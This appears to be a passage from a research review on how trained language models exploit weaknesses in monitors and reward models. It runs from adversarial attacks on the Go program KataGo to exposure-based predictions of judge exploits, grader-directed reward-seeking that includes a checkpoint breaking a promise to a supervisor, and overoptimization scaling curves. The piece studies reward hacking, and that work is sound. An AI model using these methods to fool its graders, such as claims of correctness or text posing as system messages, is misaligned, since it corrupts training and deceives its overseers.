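The win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47 to 75 percent as KataGo received more of this training. Each figure also depends on how good an attack the researchers found, so the rise doesn't mean the training made KataGo easier to beat. But another year of examples didn't remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. Their adversary led KataGo to give away two stones when a rule against repeating positions prevented it from taking a stone back. The adversary won 91 percent of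 games at 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already superhuman, but this attack weakened more than the other one when KataGo searched further.

For their own first defense, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, then trained KataGo against that adversary, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18 percent of the defender's practice games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. The defender learned to beat every earlier adversary in nearly all games, provided it searched at least a little. The final adversary still won 59 percent of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits.

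The adversaries kept finding variations on the ring, with different sizes, locations and stones inside. People see these as almost the same situation. An amateur can defend against them almost every time by capturing the stones inside the ring before losing the ring. KataGo's network apparently didn't learn such a general defense from the examples, and what it learned against one ring worked poorly against the next.

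The final defender was also a weaker Go player. At 4,096 visits per side, it lost 66 percent of its games against the undefended 2022 KataGo, even though that KataGo is much easier to exploit.

The second defense tested whether the fault lay in the network's design. KataGo and the other programs with this weakness used, or probably used, convolutional networks, which build their view of the board from small neighborhoods. Such a program might misjudge a large ring because it never takes in the whole shape. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. A retrained adversary beat it in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

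Training the adversary in that attack took 4.7 times as much computing power as training the transformer, mostly because the adversary had first learned to beat KataGo, which took much more computing power to train than the transformer did. The extra training against the transformer took less than the transformer's own training. The comparison matters because an exact copy of the victim, trained with the same computing power, would win half its games against it. The original adversary also won 2.5 percent of games against the transformer at 512 visits without any retraining, even though it loses to amateurs. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution doesn't cause the vulnerability, and they suspect that self-play does. A program that practices only against itself may rarely meet large rings, and so never learn to judge them.

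A failed attack is weak evidence that a defense works. One of Tseng and colleagues' new adversaries beat the nine-round defender in 81 percent of games at 512 visits but in only 4 percent at 4,096. That result alone might have led them to conclude that a moderate amount of search solved the problem, but their other adversary won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found a similar problem with simulated robots whose observations an attacker can slightly distort. The training settings that produced the strongest attackers against one robot often produced weak ones against another. Andam and colleagues therefore tested each robot against 2,328 trained attackers, while earlier studies typically used 30 to 200.

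In 2026 KataGo moved to transformer networks. The notice *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These are improvements in ordinary play, and strength in ordinary play had never protected KataGo from the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that a transformer alone would protect it.

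### From Go programs to monitors

KataGo plays Go and doesn't grade anyone's work, so the attack tells us about monitors only to the extent that the two situations are alike. One part of KataGo, the network that estimates the probability of winning from a given position, does work very much like a monitor. During the ring attack, that estimate was badly wrong in a way that the adversary could reproduce from game to game. In a monitor, this would be called a systematic error, and the adversary found it through training.

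It's harder to say what corresponds to a faulty output in Go, because the adversary was rewarded for actually winning the game. The closest equivalent to a gold standard is the amateur who beats the adversary. That loss shows that the adversary's play was poor and succeeded only because of how KataGo responded. A policy that fools a monitor can get its reward without any real success, because the reward is the monitor's verdict.

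A game also gives an attacker many chances. The adversary can adjust after each reply, and a single blunder by KataGo over a couple of hundred moves can decide the result. KataGo even places the stones of the ring that gets captured. A monitor that grades a finished answer contributes nothing to that answer, and the policy can't adjust partway through, which makes the monitor's job easier. However, the policy writes the entire answer, while a Go adversary places only about half the stones. If Gleave and colleagues are right that a victim is more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of its input, a monitor is worse off than KataGo in this respect.

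A more serious difference is that the attackers had access to KataGo, which gave a weak player a very strong model to help predict its opponent. A policy in ordinary training gets one score for each output it submits and can't try out alternatives in between. But the robot experiments suggest that such access isn't essential. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries could only play and find out whether they had won, which is close to what a policy learns from a monitor that accepts or rejects its outputs. Pelrine had no access to the network during play either, though the search that first found the weakness had relied on it.

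Wang and colleagues also set out to find a weakness, and used a curriculum to help the adversary get started. Developers training a language model don't normally do either, and if the monitor rejects all of a policy's faulty outputs, the policy may get stuck like the chess attacker. Language models have an advantage over that attacker because they start out able to write plausible text, so some of their faulty outputs may get past the monitor before any training against it.

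A policy can also earn a monitor's approval by doing good work. The Go adversary could in principle have won by becoming better than a superhuman player, but using an exploit was far easier. Language models can reach a correct answer on many of their training tasks, and training may reinforce that instead of an exploit. The Go results show that a large lead in skill does not rule out an exploit, but they don't show how often a policy in ordinary training would find one.

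Finally, KataGo didn't learn while the adversary trained against it. A frozen monitor wouldn't either, but developers can also retrain a monitor as the policy changes. The Go experiments give some reason to think this would help. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack took little computing power, and in their nine-round contest the attacking side used 18 times as much as the defending side. They suggest that a defender might do better if it updated while the attacker was still learning, but the defenders they tested all stopped learning before the final attack began.

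## How training finds a weakness the policy does not understand

In Gleave and colleagues' robot contests, the blocker that won by lying on the ground had no way of learning why the runner fell. A language model can likewise find a monitor's errors without learning why they occur, because training reinforces whatever the monitor accepts. The model doesn't need to represent the monitor at all.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. For a fixed trait of an output, such as citing an invented source, it reads

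change in the trait's average level = covariance(reweighting, trait)

An output's reweighting is its probability after an update divided by its probability before. The covariance between a trait and the reweighting is positive if outputs with the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose 2 percent of a policy's outputs cite an invented source, and an update makes each of them 1.5 times as probable. The covariance is 0.02 × 1.5 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.01, so their share rises by one percentage point, to 3 percent.

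The equation does not explain why the two quantities vary together. Soubki and colleagues trained a toy policy on 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, and rewarded only a hidden quality of the answers. A trait that the reward ignored still spread if it was more common among good answers, and faded if it was less common among them. In small language models trained with GRPO, the equation also closely tracked how much a user's wrong hints swayed the model's arithmetic answers, although the reward depended only on correctness.

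If a monitor reliably accepts one kind of faulty output, that fault has a positive covariance with the monitor's score, while purely random errors create no covariance on average. But if none of the outputs show a trait, its covariance is zero, no matter how highly the monitor would have scored it.

### Counting accepted faults

One lucky acceptance changes a policy very little, so an exploit takes hold only if the acceptances keep coming. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, estimate how fast they come. If a policy produces N samples per training step and a share p of them show some faulty pattern, then on average Np samples show it. If the monitor accepts a share a of those, training rewards Npa of them. Lyu and colleagues call this number the pattern's exposure:

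exposure = samples per step × rate of the pattern × its false acceptance rate

Suppose each training step uses 256 samples, the policy produces a faulty pattern in 1 percent of them, and the monitor accepts that pattern 80 percent of the time. Training then rewards about 2 faults per step, and collecting 300 of them takes about 150 steps if the rate stays constant. If the policy produces the pattern in only 0.01 percent of samples, training rewards a fault about once in 49 steps, and collecting 300 takes about 15,000 steps.

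The figure of 300 comes from a check that Lyu and colleagues ran with a judge rigged to accept any answer that ignored the requested format. The policy began exploiting this flaw at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. The figure is only a rough guide to scale. In a real run, the rewards also come faster over time, because each one makes the pattern a little more common.

### Why hard problems favor exploits

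The number of rewarded faults is only half of the story, because GRPO gives some rewards much more weight than others. Suppose a monitor gives accepted answers a score of 1 and rejected ones 0, and accepts a share q of a group of eight. The group's average score is q. The variance, estimated from eight scores, is 8q(1 − q)/7. (The 7 is there because Lyu and colleagues' version of GRPO divides by one less than the group size, a common correction for small samples.) An accepted answer scores 1 − q above the average, so

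advantage = (1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

If the monitor accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer's advantage is 2.47, compared with 0.54 for each accepted answer if it accepts six. On a hard problem, the policy rarely gets an honest answer accepted, so an accepted exploit is often the only success in its group and receives the larger advantage. On an easy problem, several correct answers are accepted too, so the exploit's advantage is smaller.

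Rejections widen the difference, because a rejected answer has an advantage of −0.35 in the first group and −1.62 in the second. With q treated as fixed, an exploit that the monitor accepts 80 percent of the time therefore gains about 1.9 per attempt on the hard problem and about 0.1 on the easy one. In general, a pattern gains on average only if the monitor accepts it more often than it accepts the rest of the group, so a policy that already solves most of its problems has little to gain from an exploit that sometimes fails.

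### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which of a judge's errors a policy will exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a policy with 1.5 billion weights, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge saw the reference answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, served as the gold standard.

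The researchers studied 14 kinds of worthless answer, including answers without content, unsupported claims of correctness and text written to look like instructions to the grader. They chose one example of each kind and measured how often each judge accepted it across 471 problems.

On its own, the policy produced answers of any of the 14 kinds in only 19 of 174,760 samples, or about 0.01 percent. So before reinforcement learning, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless answers of these kinds. They trained three versions of the policy, and each kind made up 0.3 percent of the examples for one version, 1.2 percent for another and 4.0 percent for the third. This let them separate how often the policy produced each kind from how often a judge accepted it. They then measured the actual rates from 4,000 samples for each version on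 each set of problems, and recorded their predictions.

The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges. Each run lasted 300 steps of 256 samples, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the share of all test outputs that were faulty answers of that kind and accepted by the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

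Twelve runs ended in exploitation. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the judge's false acceptance rate on a pattern multiplied by how often the policy produced it. That pattern had the highest false acceptance rate in only 6 of the runs and was the one the policy produced most often in only 2. In 5 runs, it ranked first on neither measure.

The judge's static accuracy did not help predict which patterns the policy would exploit. On the 24 runs with the four main judges, Lyu and colleagues calculated how often each measure ranked a randomly chosen exploited pattern above an unexploited one. Exposure did so 97 percent of the time, the false acceptance rate for the pattern 94 percent, and the policy's rate of producing it 85 percent. The judge's inaccuracy did so only 38 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. For example, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B,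 a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fine-tuned to check answers, has a balanced accuracy of 97.9 percent, compared with 93.3 percent for the original. Yet on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted one kind of empty answer on 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for the original.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. Doubling it roughly halved the number of steps before that point. By then, the exploited patterns had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times, so the number of rewards needed was only loosely constant.

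Problem difficulty mattered as much as the formula suggests. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of runs that differed only in their problem set, which was either hard (the original policy solved about 17 percent) or easy (about 76 percent). The policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems in 7 pairs, and only on the easy problems in none. Some patterns with an exposure above 9 did not develop into exploits on easy problems. An accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on the hard problems as on the easy ones, which suggests that training on easier problems could be a partial remedy. But the two sets came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

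The weak point of the experiment is that the 14 kinds of planted answers together replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more trials with only two kinds each, making up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern would be exploited first, while either the policy's rate or the judge's false acceptance rate predicted the other. Exposure predicted the first exploit correctly in all six trials. The table gives one of the two trials for each pair.

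| Judge | Kind of worthless answer | Policy's rate before training | Judge's false acceptance rate | Exposure | Exploitation begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.2% | 61% | 3.4 | Step 50 |
| | Claim of correctness without working | 0.4% | 90% | 0.9 | Step 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No content | 2.6% | 69% | 4.6 | Step 40 |
| | Opening phrase only | 0.6% | 86% | 1.2 | Step 170 |
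| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of correctness without working | 1.6% | 90% | 3.7 | Step 50 |
| | Text posing as a system message | 2.0% | 30% | 1.6 | Never |

In the first two runs, the other exploit had replaced the first by step 300. This happened because the group average rose. Early on, the judge accepts only about a fifth of the policy's answers, so either exploit beats the average, and the one that appears more often spreads first. Once an exploit that the judge accepts 69 percent of the time makes up most of the group, the average is close to 69 percent, and only answers that the judge accepts more often can still gain. Lyu and colleagues saw such takeovers in six runs, and in each the later pattern had the higher false acceptance rate. Training can therefore start with a mediocre exploit and move on to a better one, provided the policy still samples the better one. In another run, the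 policy had stopped producing the better exploit before it could spread, and the first one stayed.

When Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, the policy exploited another pattern in all four. Exposure correctly identified three of these. In the two runs where the rule blocked the original exploit, the policy found a replacement only 10 and 20 steps later than it had found the original.

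### The judges larger than the policy

Most of these judges were about the policy's size, so the experiment's evidence about stronger monitors comes mainly from two of them. One, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has almost five times as many weights as the policy and judged the policy's ordinary answers with 98.7 percent balanced accuracy. The policy exploited it in both runs that planted only two kinds of answer.

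Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, has more than twenty times as many weights as the policy. It regularly accepted only one of the 14 worthless answers, but it accepted that one on 84.7 percent of problems. Lyu and colleagues don't list the individual runs with this judge. They report that a threshold of 1.92 rewarded faults per step, taken from the main judges, correctly predicted whether the policy would exploit the judge in all but one of the runs with the three additional judges. The exception involved a different judge. With the accepted pattern at the 4 percent dose, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would have rewarded around 8 or 9 faults per step, so the policy must have exploited it in that run. At the 0.3 percent dose, they predicted no exploitation, and there was none.

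The even newer Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 kinds of worthless answer on at most 1.5 percent of problems. Exposure would have stayed below 0.17 even at the highest rate at which the policy produced the patterns this monitor accepted, so Lyu and colleagues didn't train against it. The monitor may make errors outside the 14 kinds, but for these it was a much less promising target than the slightly larger Qwen3.6 model.

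### The limits of exploration

Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on correct answers only, with no planted answers, and then ran three controls against Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the most vulnerable judge. None showed exploitation within 300 steps, while all three matching runs with planted answers did. In a separate run against the fine-tuned verifier, also without planted answers, the policy produced only 5 worthless answers of the known kinds in 76,800 samples.

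No policy exploited one of the judges, xVerify-0.5B-I, in any of its six runs, even with the answers planted. This model was trained specifically to verify answers, and it accepted each of the 14 examples on at most 0.4 percent of problems. It was the smallest judge in the experiment, with a third as many weights as the policy, yet it did better than models many times its size, at least against these exploits.

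*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, reports similar trouble with programming problems. The group built about 750 problems with 26 kinds of deliberately exploitable checker, and the problem descriptions included hints from which a model could deduce each exploit. It then trained Qwen 3 models, mostly with 8 and 14 billion weights, using several forms of reinforcement learning. The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts at a solution that had bugs but passed because the tests were not thorough enough.

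The policies seldom tried the exploits. The monitor's skill cannot explain this, because these checkers were programs with planted holes rather than stronger models. EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded on about 35 percent. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. Exposure depends on how often a model uses exploits unprompted, and the two models differed greatly in this despite being about equally able to find them.

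Unplanted exploits have turned up elsewhere. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), until it was producing little more than the opening phrase of a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion weights, was given the correct answer but consistently accepted these openings. The paper describes no planting, and the researchers discovered the weakness only because the run failed, then tested other judges for it. Many ordinary solutions begin with such a phrase, so perhaps the policy needed only to stop early, a much smaller change than inventing a message to the grader.

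Null results from small runs are also less reassuring about larger ones. A 300-step run in Lyu and colleagues' setup draws 76,800 samples, whereas DeepSeek drew about 5.3 million to train R1-Zero. If a pattern appeared in 0.01 percent of samples and the judge accepted it 80 percent of the time, it would be rewarded about 6 times in the smaller run and over 400 times in the larger one. The larger run still might not learn the exploit, because such infrequent rewards may have no lasting effect if other updates make the pattern less likely. Lyu and colleagues note that planted patterns decay unless the judge accepts them.

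A policy can also learn to cheat from its fine-tuning data, before reinforcement learning begins. That data often comes from other models, some of which cheat. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which cheating in about 1 percent of the fine-tuning data was enough for the behavior to resurface in reinforcement learning.

### Policies that aim at their grader

When a policy learns exploits through exposure, each exploit is a separate habit that training has to reward. A policy that reasons about what its grader rewards could produce many exploits from a single habit, including some that training has never rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking, defined as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because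 a model trying to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one trying to do the task wherever the grader rewards good work.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, test whether a model follows the grader or its users by changing what it believes each prefers. They fine-tune two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and the other copy's documents swap these preferences. The more the copies' behavior follows the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the original model was. The documents describe only preferences and not how a model behaves, so the copies have no behavior to imitate.

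They applied this to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents set any two of those three against each other, the results changed comparatively little between checkpoints. This is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorb documents better.

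In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. It did so 9 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The early checkpoint's rates were 40 and 24 percent. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any documents, so the documents hadn't taught it to do this. Its honesty had come to depend on whether it thought the grader was rewarding honesty.

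Training on exploits had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. The model built on gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The one built on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that specific exploit.

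The evidence for a rise during ordinary training comes from a single run of a single model, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the rise on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Its training may not produce reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and they warn that a null result on a new model could also mean that the method was poorly tuned for it. The interpretation of o3 is also disputed. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* objects to saying that o3 merely seeks reward within each task at the end of this training, and concludes that "we can't tell what it is".

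None of these experiments measured whether a reward-seeking policy fools a stronger monitor. Højmark and colleagues told their models what the grader preferred, whereas a weaker policy would have to work out where a monitor goes wrong, and its guesses could be poor. Reward-seeking would probably matter first by affecting what the policy tries, since a policy that thinks about passing the check has a reason to try things that an honest policy would almost never sample. EleutherAI's models found many more exploits when the prompt told them to look, and a reward-seeking policy may look without being told.

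Varied training may encourage this habit of reasoning about what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to compare such reasoning with behaviors that score well without it, and finds that more diverse training can make the reasoning more common than those behaviors even when it starts out rarer. For example, if a policy's 256 samples per step are spread evenly over 64 kinds of task, each with its own flawed grader, an exploit specific to one grader can appear in only 4 samples per step, while reasoning about what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 256.

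## How the monitor's score and real quality come apart

The judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiments accepted or rejected each answer. A reward model gives a score instead, so it can overrate an output by a little or a lot. Training against it raises the average score, partly because the outputs improve and partly because the reward model overrates them more.

Researchers usually discuss this problem as an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart warned, in the context of monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. The version people quote today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version is precise enough to predict what happens to a monitor. Optimizing a flawed score might still do some good, and it might do harm only after a lot of optimization.

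### Noise that is independent of quality

In the simplest model, a monitor's score is the output's real quality plus some noise:

score = quality + noise

Suppose the noise is independent of quality, so that knowing how good an output is tells us nothing about how badly the monitor misjudges it. Suppose also that both follow normal distributions (bell curves), and measure each from its average. The average quality of outputs with a given score is then the score multiplied by covariance(quality, score) / variance(score). Quality has no covariance with the noise, so its covariance with the score is just its own variance. The variance of the score is the sum of the two variances. This gives

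average quality at score s = s × variance(quality) / (variance(quality) + variance(noise))

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula and an approximate version for noise confined to a small range. Selecting for a high score raises quality and noise in proportion to their variances.

If quality has a variance of 3 and the noise a variance of 1, three quarters of any gain in score is real. The best-scoring of 16 outputs will on average score about 3.5 points above the mean, of which 2.6 are quality and 0.9 are noise. The best of 1,000 will average about 6.5 points above the mean, of which 4.9 are quality and 1.6 are noise. The top score therefore overstates quality by more as the developer draws more outputs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the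 winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

But the winner's quality still goes up on average. The fraction in the formula is positive whenever quality varies, so a higher score means higher average quality. Noise of this kind only makes selection less efficient and the score too optimistic.

Other kinds of independent noise can undo the gains, but they can't reduce quality below its starting level. Between two outputs with the same noise, the better one scores higher, so any rule that favors high scores favors the better output. This holds for every value of the noise, so selection can't favor worse outputs overall.

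Gains in quality can disappear if the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the noise has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the average quality of outputs above a score threshold returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. This happens because huge scores then almost always come from one huge error. If the noise has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit.

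Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion weights, to see whether the scores had heavy tails. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. A direct search for strings that the larger model would overrate found no enormous scores either. A monitor that grades on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, can't produce enormous scores at all. So heavy tails probably aren't the main reason training against monitors goes wrong.

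### Errors that depend on the output

A more likely reason is that a monitor's errors aren't independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the error averages zero at every level of quality, yet the score and quality still diverge. Quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The monitor scores outputs perfectly if their quality is below −1 or above 1, but adds normal noise with a variance of 4 to the scores of those in between.

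If a developer keeps only outputs that score at least 1, their average quality is about 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the average to about 0.34, because very few outputs deserve a score that high, and ordinary outputs that the monitor has overrated far outnumber them.

The Price equation from the previous section, with quality as the trait, describes the general case. When training maximizes average score − β × KL divergence, the best possible policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that the resulting change in quality is

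change in average quality = covariance(quality, e^(score/β) / average of e^(score/β))

with the covariance and the average taken over the starting policy's outputs. The exponential shows why a loose KL penalty is risky. If a monitor overrates an output by 0.5 points, the error multiplies that output's weight by e^(0.5/β) before rescaling. That factor is about 2.7 when β is 0.5, and 148 when β is 0.1.

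Even if a monitor ranks the starting policy's outputs well, pushing a later policy toward higher scores can also lower quality. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) follows the best possible policy as the push toward high scores gets stronger. At each point, quality rises if it has a positive covariance with the score among the current policy's outputs and falls if the covariance is negative, so a positive covariance at the start doesn't guarantee that quality will keep rising.

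Gao and colleagues give answer length as a possible example. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, even past the point where the extra text helps.

### The rise and fall of quality

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can go before this happens. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights as the gold standard instead. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

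They then optimized a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion weights against each frozen reward model, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning with PPO and no KL penalty. As optimization continued, the smaller reward model's score kept rising, but the gold model's score rose at first and then fell, which is called overoptimization.

Two simple curves fit the results. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, which measures quality and starts at zero, is d(a − b d) for best-of-n and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning, where log is the natural logarithm. In best-of-n, a is how fast quality rises at first. In both curves, b is how strongly the reward model's errors reduce quality. The values of a and b differ between the two methods and from one reward model to another.

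Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The best-of-n curve is ad − bd², with slope a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b). The reinforcement learning curve is ad − bd log d, with slope a − b − b log d. This slope is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1).

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality | d(a − b d) | d(a − b log d) |
| Distance at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
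| Gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b × e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | a/b | e^(a/b) |

The following values illustrate how much b matters, but they are not estimates from the experiments. For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.2, quality peaks at d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural), which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 samples. The gain is 1.25 at the peak and falls to zero by d = 5. With a monitor whose b is 0.1, quality instead peaks at d = 5, where the gain is 2.5.

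Reaching d = 5 through best-of-n would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, so with values like these a developer could lose some of the gains but would be very unlikely to lose them all. Reinforcement learning can reach a much larger d, and the point where quality peaks is far more sensitive to b than under best-of-n. If a/b is 2, quality peaks at d = 2.7, or about 7 nats. Halving b moves the peak to d = 20, or about 400 nats.

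Gao and colleagues found these curves by trying several functional forms. They chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve can't be exactly right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Choi and colleagues have since derived the shape of the best-of-n curve for small amounts of optimization. For a slight push toward high scores, the KL divergence grows with the square of the push, so its square root is the natural measure of distance. The gain in quality is then approximately A × √KL + B × KL, which matches d(a − b d) with d = √KL, a = A and b = −B. A equals √2 times the correlation between score and quality times the standard deviation of quality. B depends on how quality is distributed among outputs with unusually high or low scores, which the correlation doesn't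 capture. So two monitors that look equally accurate on a test set can differ in how soon their gains level off.

This derivation covers only the beginning of the curve, and Choi and colleagues tested it only up to 0.1 nats. They caution that a negative B means gains are starting to level off and doesn't predict an eventual collapse in quality. A fall isn't inevitable in theory either. Khalaf and colleagues describe four patterns under best-of-n: quality can rise throughout, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall from the start.

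### Larger reward models and larger policies

One question in Gao and colleagues' data was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 sampled answers, a reward model with 12 million weights gave its highest score to "A sponge", the right answer. Among 100 samples, its top choice was a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model, a second reward model used as the standard for real quality, scored the tornado at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. Among 30,000 samples, the first model's top choice was an answer about potholes, which the gold model also wrongly scored above the sponge, at 0.55. An experiment that uses a reward model as the gold standard therefore measures how much one monitor disagrees with a better monitor that also makes mistakes.

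A reward model this small is easy to exploit, and larger ones did better. In both curves, b fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. Under reinforcement learning, a hardly changed. Quality therefore rose higher and peaked later with larger reward models.

The 1.2-billion-weight policy still overoptimized against reward models larger than itself, the largest of which had 3 billion weights. This is early evidence that a policy doesn't need to be larger than a monitor to exploit its errors. However, the largest reward model was only two and a half times the policy's size, while the judge in Wong and colleagues' coding experiment was nearly sixty times the size of its policy. The reward models also learned the gold model's preferences only from 90,000 comparisons, so their larger size did not necessarily make them much better at telling good answers from bad.

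The size of the policy had little effect on overoptimization. Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-weight policy with one of 6 billion, using reward models with 12 million and 3 billion weights. The larger policy started with better answers and had less to gain. The researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner, but with the smaller reward model both policies reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also almost the same for both.

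If the policy had been outsmarting the reward model, a more capable policy should have done it faster. The result fits better with selection for errors, which doesn't require much skill from the policy. But the result comes from only two policies, both from the GPT-3 era. Gao and colleagues did not think their models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

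A later experiment seems at first to contradict this. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with ones written by people. Quality again rose and then fell. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest was much less prone to it.

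In these methods, however, the policy's own probabilities define the reward, so a larger policy also has a larger implicit reward model. The result may reflect the benefit of a better monitor, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, rather than a difference between weak and strong policies. The reinforcement learning curve and a best-of-n curve both fitted these results well, so the exact formulas probably matter less than the rise and fall they describe.

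The pattern also appears when the gold standard is a known correct answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that, with several reward models, best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first and then fell as the number of samples grew.

### What KL divergence does not measure

A KL divergence that looks like a safe stopping point on one method's curve may not be safe for another method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve quality and to overoptimize. Changes to a policy that affect neither the score nor quality still add to the divergence. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at the same reward-model score, the results looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak in quality.

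Monteiro Paes and colleagues confirmed the difference with newer methods. They calculated the highest score any policy could reach at each KL divergence, for a 1-billion-weight model that wrote summaries and a 7-billion-weight model trained to give safe answers. Best-of-n came close to this limit throughout, but PPO, GRPO and DPO (which trains directly on preferences) fell well short, even after an extensive search for good settings.

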